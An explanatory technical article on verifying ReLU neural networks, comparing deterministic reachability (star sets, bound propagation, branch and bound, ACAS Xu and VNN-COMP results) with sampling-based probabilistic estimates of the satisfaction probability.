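# Checking whether a ReLU network's outputs stay in a target set when its inputs are random, and how this compares with deterministic reachability

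## Networks, random inputs and target sets

Probabilistic verification of a neural network determines how likely the network's output is to fall in a target set, the set of acceptable outputs, when its input is random. For example, a network may turn noisy sensor readings into a steering command, and an engineer may want to know how often the command leaves its safe range. Deterministic verification checks whether any allowed input leads to an output outside the target set. One branch of it, reachability analysis, computes the reachable set (all outputs the network produces over a given set of inputs) or a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. Deterministic verification is the more mature field, and Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, still call the probabilistic side comparatively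 underdeveloped.

### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. In the formulation of Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every coordinate:

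hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), starting from h₀ = x.

The last layer has a matrix and a bias but no ReLU. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme, since a convolution is multiplication by a structured matrix. A unit's preactivation z is the number that enters its ReLU. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) analyze a network using activation patterns, which are strings with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU multiplies its preactivation by 1 or 0, so a layer computes D(Wh + b), where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. This map is affine (linear plus a constant), and a chain of affine maps is also affine, so the network computes a single formula f(x)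 = Ax + c for all inputs that share the pattern.

The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, which may be empty. First-layer preactivations are affine in x, so fixing which are positive gives a list of linear inequalities in x. Where those inequalities hold, the first layer's outputs are affine in x, and so are the second layer's preactivations. Fixing which of these are positive adds more linear inequalities, and the same argument applies through the last hidden layer. With n hidden units there are at most 2ⁿ polyhedra. Because the network is continuous, the affine formulas for two polyhedra agree where the polyhedra meet.

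*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) built on an earlier result that very deep networks can divide their input space into exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units, and found that this advantage already appears at moderate depth. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of a region in use. Their example network, with two inputs and six hidden units, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. Exact counting is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula) under all six, even with a single hidden layer. The number of regions matters for verification because any method that visits them one at a time has to do computation for each one.

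### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs and one hidden layer of two units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The network's inputs are uniform on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, so the probability that an input lands in any part of the square is the area of that part divided by 4. The target set is y ≤ 1.5.

Two hidden units allow at most four activation patterns, and here all four occur. The preactivations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ change sign along the two diagonals of the square, which cut it into four triangles of equal area.

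| Part of the square | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | positive | positive | y = 2x₁ |
| Top triangle | positive | not positive | y = x₁ + x₂ |
| Bottom triangle | not positive | positive | y = x₁ − x₂ |
| Left triangle | not positive | not positive | y = 0 |

As a check, the input (0.5, −0.2) gives preactivations 0.3 and 0.7, so y = 1. The point lies in the right triangle, where the formula 2x₁ also gives 1. The triangles are convex and no two share a formula, so every definition of a region gives a count of four.

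### Two questions about the same network

Write f for the network, T for the target set and B for a bounded set of allowed inputs, most often a box. T is usually the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities in the outputs. The deterministic question is:

Does f(x) lie in T for every x in B?

In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in B with f(x) outside T. In the usual vocabulary, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out, "UNSAT" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while "SAT" comes with an input that violates it. Researchers most often study local robustness, where B is a small ball around one correctly classified input and T contains the outputs that keep the classification.

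For the probabilistic question, replace the set B by a random vector X with some distribution. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, pose it this way:

Is P(f(X) lies in T) at least 1 − Δ?

The left-hand side is the satisfaction probability. The violation probability is one minus this value, and Δ, which is strictly between 0 and 1, is the largest violation probability the user will tolerate. Some methods give a yes-or-no answer to this question, and others return an estimate of the satisfaction probability or an interval around it, which the user can compare with any threshold.

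If f(x) lies in T for every x in B, and X never leaves B, then the satisfaction probability is 1, so a deterministic proof also answers the probabilistic question. The converse holds when B is the support of X, the smallest closed set that contains X with probability 1, and T includes its own boundary. If some point of the support had an output outside T, then by continuity so would every point in a small neighbourhood of it. X falls in that neighbourhood with positive probability, so the satisfaction probability would be below 1. The deterministic question over the support is therefore the probabilistic one with Δ set to zero.

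That equivalence is of little use for Gaussian noise, whose support is the whole space. But a proof can cover just part of the support. If f(x) lies in T for every x in some region R, and X falls in R with probability 1 − δ, then the satisfaction probability is at least 1 − δ, whatever the network does outside R. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) proves the general version, in which R is a union of boxes that a deterministic verifier has verified one by one. Subtracting the total probability of regions where every input violates the target from 1 gives an upper bound. For Gaussian inputs, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unbounded space with a bounded set that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability.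 With five independent Gaussian inputs, a box that extends five standard deviations each way from the mean holds about 99.9997%.

A counterexample settles the deterministic question, but it does not show how common failures are, because any single input has probability zero under a continuous distribution. If outputs move at most L times as far as inputs do, and the counterexample's output lies at distance m outside T, then every input within distance m/L also fails, and the probability of that ball is a lower bound on the violation probability. In more than a few dimensions, the ball is usually so small that the bound is useless, and the true probability could be one in a billion or one in two.

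The probabilistic question is also harder in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Finding one may take very long, but checking it takes a single run of the network. Under uniform inputs, the satisfaction probability is the share of the input volume that the network maps into T, which checking a single input cannot establish. Boetius and colleagues note that computing this probability is #P-complete, which makes the problem for general distributions #P-hard. They add that these worst-case results do not determine which instances a program can solve in practice.

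### Sound, complete, confident

A verifier is sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine. It is complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time for every problem in its class. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but incomplete. Interval arithmetic is a more useful method of this kind, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network. If the requirement is that some score stay at or above zero and the computed limits are −0.2 and 3, the method has neither proved nor refuted the requirement, because the limits may be loose. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, but acknowledged that their implementation, which uses floating-point numbers for speed, does not guarantee soundness.

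Both terms apply to probabilistic verifiers too, but completeness requires extra assumptions. Suppose the requirement is a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9 and the true value is exactly 0.9. A method that keeps tightening its bounds may go from 0.89 and 0.91 to 0.899 and 0.901 and continue forever without an answer. Boetius and colleagues assume that the true value is not exactly at the threshold, and that the output has zero probability of landing exactly on the edge of the target set. A ReLU network can violate the second assumption because its output can be constant over a whole region. In the small network above, a target of y ≤ 0 would put the outputs from the entire left triangle, which holds a quarter of the probability, on the edge. Their remedy in both cases is to tighten the requirement by a tiny amount, which seems a minor drawback. Li and colleagues avoid the threshold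 by returning an interval narrower than a chosen ε.

Sampling procedures give a different kind of guarantee. Such a procedure draws N random inputs, runs the network on them, and concludes that the satisfaction probability is at least 1 − Δ with confidence 1 − β, where a formula relates N to Δ and β. The figure 1 − Δ describes how likely the network is to satisfy the requirement on the next random input. The figure 1 − β describes how reliable the procedure is, since the N inputs may by chance miss most of the failures and lead to a false conclusion. With β = 0.001, if a thousand engineers each drew a fresh sample and ran the test, on average at most one would announce a false guarantee, and that engineer could not tell from the sample that it was false. Drawing more samples can reduce β but does not change the network's true satisfaction probability.

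Boetius and colleagues call methods of this kind "probably sound". They argue that bounds from a sound method are preferable in high-risk applications because they have no β. The argument is strongest when the bounds are also tight, since a 60% guarantee that is certain to hold may help a designer less than a 99.9% guarantee with a one-in-a-million chance of error.

### ACAS Xu

The most used benchmark in this field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Given the position and speed of an intruding aircraft, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) rate. Its designers computed the scores of these advisories in advance and stored them in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision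 Avoidance Systems* that the table covers 120 million discrete states and takes over 2 GB even after heavy downsampling, which is too much for certified avionics. They therefore trained neural networks to approximate it.

Seven variables describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, take only five and nine values in the benchmark, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. The remaining five are the inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each benchmark network has six hidden layers of 50 units, 300 ReLUs in all, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The lowest score marks the best advisory in the benchmark version of Katz and colleagues, whereas Julian and colleagues describe networks with 45 units per layer in which the highest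 score does. The crude bound on the number of activation patterns in a benchmark network is 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Property 2 says that if the intruder is far away and much slower, clear of conflict must not have the highest score, which would make it the worst advisory. The input region is a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second, with both angles free. An output is acceptable if at least one of the other four scores exceeds the score for clear of conflict, so the target set is a union of four half-spaces. The violating outputs satisfy four linear inequalities at once and form a single convex set, which is easier to describe to a verifier than the target set.

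Property 2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn. Reluplex found a counterexample in 35 of them and proved the property for the other. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable, since the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Property 2 is a good test case for probabilistic methods because the counterexamples do not show whether violations occupy most of the input region or only a small part of it.

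### Where the input distribution comes from

Sensors are the most common source of random inputs. Li and colleagues model a measured input as a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise. A Gaussian vector stays Gaussian under affine maps, so correlated noise can be rewritten as independent noise by adding a linear layer at the front of the network. The surveillance sensors in ACAS Xu are also imperfect, so a filter turns each measurement into several weighted estimates of the true state, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted score. Julian and colleagues also tested the finished system on 10 million simulated encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 in 10,000 with the networks, against 1.472 in 10,000 with the lookup table. These probabilities are for whole encounters, and they depend on the encounter model as much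 as on the networks.

Disturbances from the environment, such as gusts, need not be bounded or well behaved. Pilipovsky and colleagues test their method on Cauchy inputs, whose distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean. A uniform distribution over a box often has no physical meaning and is used only to measure what share of the inputs in the box fail. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues stress that engineers seldom know any of these distributions exactly.

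Boetius and colleagues consider a network that decides on hiring or credit, where the random input is a person drawn from a population. They require demographic parity, which means that the probability of a yes for a disadvantaged applicant, divided by the probability for an advantaged one, must be at least some γ, commonly 0.8. Each of these conditional probabilities is a ratio of two probabilities, so the verifier has to bound four probabilities and combine the bounds before comparing the result with γ.

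## How deterministic methods find every reachable output

Exact deterministic methods compute the reachable set by following each linear piece of the network separately. Other methods reduce computation by over-approximating the set and refining the approximation only where it is too loose to determine whether the outputs stay in the target set. The fastest current tools use this second approach, but exact enumeration remains useful when someone needs to know every input whose output falls outside the target set.

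### Star sets and exact enumeration

Exact reachability needs a description of a set of vectors that a program can push through a layer. Several tools use star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, some vectors v₁, …, vₘ called generators, and a list of linear constraints on m coefficients. It contains every point

c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ

whose coefficients a₁, …, aₘ satisfy the constraints. The input square of the small network is the star with centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints that a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1. Here the coefficients are simply the inputs x₁ and x₂. A star with no constraints beyond these limits of −1 and 1 is a zonotope, a simpler shape that is cheaper to compute with.

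An affine layer maps h to Wh + b, so it moves the centre c to Wc + b and turns each generator v into Wv. The constraints do not change, and the result is exact.

The algorithm handles the ReLUs one unit at a time. It first finds the smallest and largest values of the unit's preactivation z over the star by solving two linear programs, which minimize and maximize a linear function under linear constraints. If the smallest value is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If the largest value is at most 0, the algorithm sets the unit's coordinate to 0 in the centre and in every generator. Otherwise, z can take either sign, and the algorithm splits the star into two copies. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one copy and keeps its coordinate unchanged, then adds z ≤ 0 to the other and sets its coordinate to 0.

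After the last layer, the union of all the stars is exactly the reachable set. To check a target set, the algorithm adds to each output star the inequalities that describe a violation, then solves one more linear program. Any solution is a list of coefficients for the original input set, so it directly gives an input whose output falls outside the target set.

In the small network, the first layer turns the two generators into (1, 1) and (1, −1). The new star's coordinates are the preactivations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its shape is a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The first preactivation ranges from −2 to 2, so the star splits. In each half the second preactivation still ranges from −2 to 2, so each half splits again. The output layer adds the two coordinates. Three of the four final stars give the interval [0, 2] and the fourth gives only 0, so the exact reachable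 set is [0, 2].

The claim y ≤ 2.5 is therefore true, and the claim y ≤ 1.5 is false. Adding the condition y > 1.5 to the four stars leaves three non-empty stars, which together contain all the inputs that violate the second claim: those with x₁ > 0.75 in the right triangle, x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 in the top one and x₁ − x₂ > 1.5 in the bottom one. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) also attaches a probability distribution to the coefficients, so the same enumeration yields the probability of a violation.

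### How many pieces there can be

Each undecided unit can double the number of stars, so a network with n hidden units can produce up to 2ⁿ of them. Katz and colleagues report that the same exponential growth occurs in practice when a general-purpose solver treats each ReLU as an either-or choice, which limits that approach to very small networks.

The count is often far below 2ⁿ, because many combinations of signs are impossible and the linear programs reveal this. Having few inputs helps a great deal. Each of the 50 preactivations in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network is zero along a hyperplane in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty hyperplanes cut that space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, whereas 50 signs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Later layers cut the pieces further, but the input region of a property usually covers only some of them. For property 2, Tran and colleagues obtained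 376,352 output sets on one network, where the crude bound is 2³⁰⁰. (That network was not among the 36 to which the property originally applied, but later benchmarks check it on all 45.)

Every method probably takes exponential time on some problems, because verification is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues proved the NP-hardness by turning a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. The puzzle is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "p or q or not r". No known algorithm solves every such puzzle in polynomial time.

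The network has one input per logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ (a literal is a variable or its negation), the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 when two or three literals are true. Adding up the values of all n clauses gives n exactly when every clause holds, so the question "can this output reach n?" is the original puzzle.

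The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and three literals at 1/3 would also satisfy a clause, so the network needs a second output that rules out fractions. Katz and colleagues give a formula for this, but x = 1/2 also satisfies it. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) works instead, because it is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring it to be at most 0 for each input leaves only 0 and 1. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network with one hidden layer could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

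*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on 100 such networks, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools settled all 100 correctly, so problems of this size can be solved despite the NP-hardness result. nnenum, a tool based on star sets, settled 31.

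### Interval arithmetic and linear bounds

Interval arithmetic avoids splitting. It computes the upper limit of a preactivation using the upper limits of incoming values with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. For the lower limit, it swaps these choices. The ReLU then raises any negative limit to 0.

In the small network, both preactivations range from −2 to 2, so each hidden unit outputs a value between 0 and 2, and their sum is bounded between 0 and 4. The upper bound is twice the true maximum. It is loose because x₁ + x₂ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and x₁ − x₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so no input produces both extremes. The intervals can't rule out this combination because they don't record which inputs produce each value.

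Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of numbers. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the standard rule for a ReLU whose preactivation z lies between ℓ and u. If ℓ ≥ 0, the output is z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0. If the sign is undecided, two lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1.

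The upper line joins (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. A verifier can tune the slope α of the lower line to get the tightest final bound.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this rule backwards through the network. To find an upper bound on an output, it starts from the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of hidden units. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight by its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of the last hidden layer's preactivations. These are affine in the previous layer's units, so CROWN repeats the replacement layer by layer until it reaches the input. This gives one linear function of x that bounds the network's output from above everywhere in the box. CROWN maximizes this function over the box by setting each input separately to whichever end of its range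 gives the larger value. The lines depend on limits ℓ and u for each preactivation, which CROWN computes by the same procedure, one layer at a time.

In the small network, both preactivations have ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 for each. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The largest value of x₁ + 2 over the square is 3. With α = 0, the lower lines give the exact bound y ≥ 0.

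So the computed upper bound falls from 4 to 3, but the true value is 2. No choice of lines for the separate units can close this gap. Any line that stays on or above the ReLU's graph from −2 to 2 must have a height of at least 1 at z = 0. At the corner (1, 1), the first unit's preactivation is 2 and the second's is 0, so the combined bound there is at least 2 + 1 = 3. Shmuel and Katz call this limit on unit-by-unit methods the convex relaxation barrier. Multi-neuron relaxations avoid it by using inequalities that involve several units at once. Here the single inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two hidden units, would lower the bound to 2.

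Finding such inequalities for every unit of a large network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz compute them for only a few units, chosen by the rules verifiers normally use to decide where to split. In their tests on classifiers of handwritten digits, this helped the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems and cut its running time by 17%.

Star-set methods can also avoid splitting. For each undecided unit, the algorithm adds a new coefficient h with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), which describe a triangle around the ReLU's graph. This keeps a single star, which gains one coefficient per undecided unit. On the small network, this also gives 3.

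### Branch and bound

An over-approximation can prove a claim but cannot refute one. The bound of 3 proves that y ≤ 3 but leaves undecided both y ≤ 2.5, which is true, and y ≤ 1.5, which is false.

After a failed proof, a verifier can look for a counterexample where the bound is largest. The bound x₁ + 2 is largest along the edge x₁ = 1, so the input (1, 0) is a natural candidate. Running the network on it gives y = 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5. This output satisfies y ≤ 2.5, so for that property the verifier has to tighten its bounds.

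Branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into sub-problems. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The verifier computes bounds for a sub-problem. If they prove the claim there, the verifier closes the sub-problem. If not, it checks whether the candidate input is a real counterexample, and stops if it is. Otherwise, it splits the sub-problem and repeats the process on each part.

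The verifier can split on the sign of a preactivation. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, suppose it splits on the sign of z₁ = x₁ + x₂.

- Where z₁ ≤ 0, the first hidden unit outputs 0. Only the second still needs its upper line, so y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This part is closed.
- Where z₁ ≥ 0, the first unit outputs z₁ exactly, and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. At the corner (1, 1) this is still 3, so the verifier splits again, on z₂ = x₁ − x₂. If z₂ ≥ 0, the output is 2x₁, and if z₂ ≤ 0, it is x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2.

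The claim is proved, and the bound of 2 is exact. The proof has three final parts, compared with four pieces in exact enumeration, because one bound covered both the bottom and left triangles. In large networks, such savings determine whether a verifier finishes.

The other way is to split the input box. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 changes the limits of the preactivations, which changes the upper lines. In the left half the bound becomes (2x₁ + 4)/3, which is at most 4/3. In the right half it is 4(x₁ + 1)/3, which reaches about 2.67 and is still too high. Cutting the right half at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes are enough to prove the claim.

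Splitting on inputs can fail to prove a claim that splitting on signs can prove. Suppose the claim were y ≤ 2, where 2 is the exact maximum of y. The three-part proof above already proves this. If we split the inputs into boxes instead, some box always contains the corner (1, 1), and the line x₁ = x₂, where z₂ changes sign, runs through that box however small it is. The verifier must therefore use the upper line for the second unit there, so the bound at the corner gets closer to 2 with more splitting but always stays slightly above it. Splitting on signs always ends after at most 2ⁿ combinations, so the method is complete if the verifier solves each fully split part exactly.

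The number of inputs matters even more when choosing whether to split inputs or ReLUs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷². PyRAT, a zonotope-based verifier that took part in the competition, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, another such verifier, splits both at once.

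Much of the progress since Katz and colleagues has come from using each split more effectively. Their program, Reluplex, first looked for values that satisfied all the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs. It then repaired violated ReLUs one by one, and split a unit only after repairing it too many times. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool in the competition, instead runs linear bound propagation on many sub-problems in parallel on a graphics processor. The α refers to the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, and the β to a way of using the constraints that splitting adds.

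The β step accounts for the fact that a split also shrinks the region of allowed inputs, which plain bound propagation ignores. In the part where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the output y is x₁ + x₂. Its minimum over the whole square is −2, but it is never negative in this part. Because z₁ ≥ 0 here, y − βz₁ is a valid lower bound on y for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1 this expression is 0 everywhere, which gives the exact bound y ≥ 0. In general, the verifier adjusts the β and α values together.

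Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe another addition to α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a region that the bounds have already shown to be safe. In the small network, the first bound, y ≤ x₁ + 2, already proves the claim y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. Only the strip from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 1 is left, and recomputing the bound there gives an upper bound of 2.4, which proves the claim without any split. The developers report that on one family of control problems, Clip-and-Verify cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

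### Finding one violation or all of them

A deterministic verifier can stop once it finds a counterexample, and it can often find one without branch and bound. Most tools begin with an attack, which runs the network on promising inputs and follows the gradient towards a violation. For example, if the small network's target is y ≤ 1.5, an attack can start from (0.5, −0.2), where y = 1. The output there is 2x₁, so the gradient points towards larger x₁, and any step that takes x₁ past 0.75 gives a violation. The attack needs only a few network evaluations and does not have to examine the other linear pieces.

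To list all violations, a method can stop splitting a sub-problem only when a bound shows that every input there is acceptable or that every input there violates the target. It has to keep splitting any sub-problem that contains both kinds of input, often down to single linear pieces, and after finding one violation it still has to find the others.

In the ACAS Xu example from Tran and colleagues, 80,621 of the network's 376,352 output sets for property 2 contained violations. Checking these sets in random order would find the first violation after about five sets on average, whereas a full list requires all 376,352. In their comparison, the exhaustive tool NNV took 13,740 seconds and nnenum, which stops at the first counterexample, took 1.6 seconds, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

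The order in which branch and bound visits sub-problems also affects its speed. The classic version visits them in the order it creates them. Zhang and colleagues instead start with those that look most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how badly the bound fails and how often the sub-problem has already been split. On 690 robustness problems for image classifiers, this was up to 80 times faster than existing approaches. The improvement was largest where a counterexample existed. This is expected, because when the claim is true there is no counterexample to find, and the verifier has to close every sub-problem whatever the order.

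Attacks can also miss counterexamples. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has 60 problems, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. A simple baseline tool that relies on such an attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck, another branch-and-bound tool, found 39.

### How far current verifiers scale

The competition gives every tool hardware of equal cost and a time limit per problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect answer loses 150. In Ladner and colleagues' results for 2026, α,β-CROWN came first in the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, followed by Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). The α,β-CROWN team also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that the team's 2024 win was its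 fourth in a row, which makes the 2026 win its sixth.

Vibecheck, new in 2026, combines most of the techniques above, including zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes and branch and bound. Its developers wrote it over two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. It gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

ACAS Xu is no longer a hard benchmark. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, 139 with proofs and 47 with counterexamples, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Exact geometric methods still do well on ACAS Xu. For example, nnenum produced all 139 proofs, but it came eleventh overall because it solved far fewer of the problems on larger networks.

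The table compares α,β-CROWN with the SuperSimple baseline, which runs an attack and then linear bound propagation but never splits the problem into subproblems. The difference between their results roughly shows how much branch and bound adds.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
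| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 35 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

SuperSimple is at a disadvantage in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet rows because the designers of those benchmarks had already removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple solved 68 problems there, all by finding counterexamples. In the malware row, by contrast, splitting is almost unnecessary.

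Network size alone does not predict difficulty well. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. A large network can be easy to verify when the allowed input changes are so small that nearly all units keep their sign. In a separate experiment on VGG16, Tran and colleagues let 3,000 pixel values vary by 0.001/255 each. Their final star had 4,871 coefficients. If 3,000 of these describe the pixels, at most 1,871 are left for undecided units, in a network with millions of units.

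More direct evidence comes from ReLUSplitter, a program that generates benchmark problems by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more units with an undecided sign. The rewrite makes the property harder to verify without changing whether it holds. Two tools still solved all 120 problems in the ReLUSplitter benchmark in 2026.

The hardest problems for current tools include verifying the robustness of image classifiers that were trained to be verifiable. In a test of six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 problems from this set, chosen to include many of the difficult ones, and its best result was 38.

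Incorrect answers are still common, even from tools whose methods are sound in theory. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. Of those 94, 86 were on a single text-classification benchmark, where NeuralSAT scored zero despite solving 89% of the problems. Programming errors and rounding can both cause incorrect answers. The competition's organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But false proofs could easily go unnoticed on that benchmark, because its designers had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

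## Estimating the probability from samples

The simplest way to estimate the satisfaction probability is to run the network on N random inputs and count how many outputs land in the target set. If k of them do, the estimate is k/N, and we then need to work out how far it could be from the true value. This procedure uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for any activation function, and even for a whole simulator that contains a network.

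The small network is a convenient test because its satisfaction probability is easy to compute by hand. The inputs that violate y ≤ 1.5 fill three pieces of the square, with areas 0.4375, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Dividing their total by the square's area, 4, gives a violation probability of 0.140625, so the satisfaction probability is 0.859375.

### How many samples an estimate needs

Each run of the network is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, the satisfaction probability. The network and the input distribution affect the number of heads only through p, so the required number of samples, N, does not depend on the number of inputs, layers or weights. A five-input ACAS Xu network and an image classifier with 150,000 inputs need the same N, although each run of the classifier takes longer.

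Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|k/N − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c > 0 is at most its mean divided by c. For any s > 0, the estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when e^(s(k − Np)) is at least e^(sNε), so the probability of this is at most the mean of e^(s(k − Np)) divided by e^(sNε). Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of N equal factors, one per draw. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), since a draw adds either 0 or 1 to the count. The probability is therefore at most e^(Ns²/8 − sNε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). The same argument bounds the probability that the estimate is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

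Setting the right-hand side to at most β gives the sample size:

N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, N is 38,005. In the small network, about 32,661 of the sampled outputs should satisfy y ≤ 1.5, which would place p between 0.849 and 0.869 with 99.9% confidence. Halving ε quadruples N, whereas dividing β by ten adds only about 11,500 samples.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p but is loose when p is close to 0 or 1. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Clopper-Pearson interval as a common choice for probabilities. This interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count and contains every p for which the observed count would not be unusually high or low. For 32,661 successes in 38,005 runs, it extends about 0.006 each way, compared with 0.01 for Hoeffding's inequality.

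*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on Hoeffding's inequality, applying it to networks that carry a hidden state from one time step to the next. The method estimates the share of hidden states that violate a requirement, with errors coming from both a trained classifier and the sampling. For an error of 0.02 from each source and 99.9% confidence, the paper gives a sample size of 10,362 for each, but its formula gives 9,502. Splitting the 0.1% failure probability equally between the two sources would give 10,368.

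### Many thresholds from one sample

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single target set fixed before the samples are drawn. Its guarantee may therefore not hold if an engineer sees the results for y ≤ 1.5 and then uses the same samples to check y ≤ 1.7. If the engineer tries many thresholds this way and reports the most favourable one, the probability of being wrong can exceed β.

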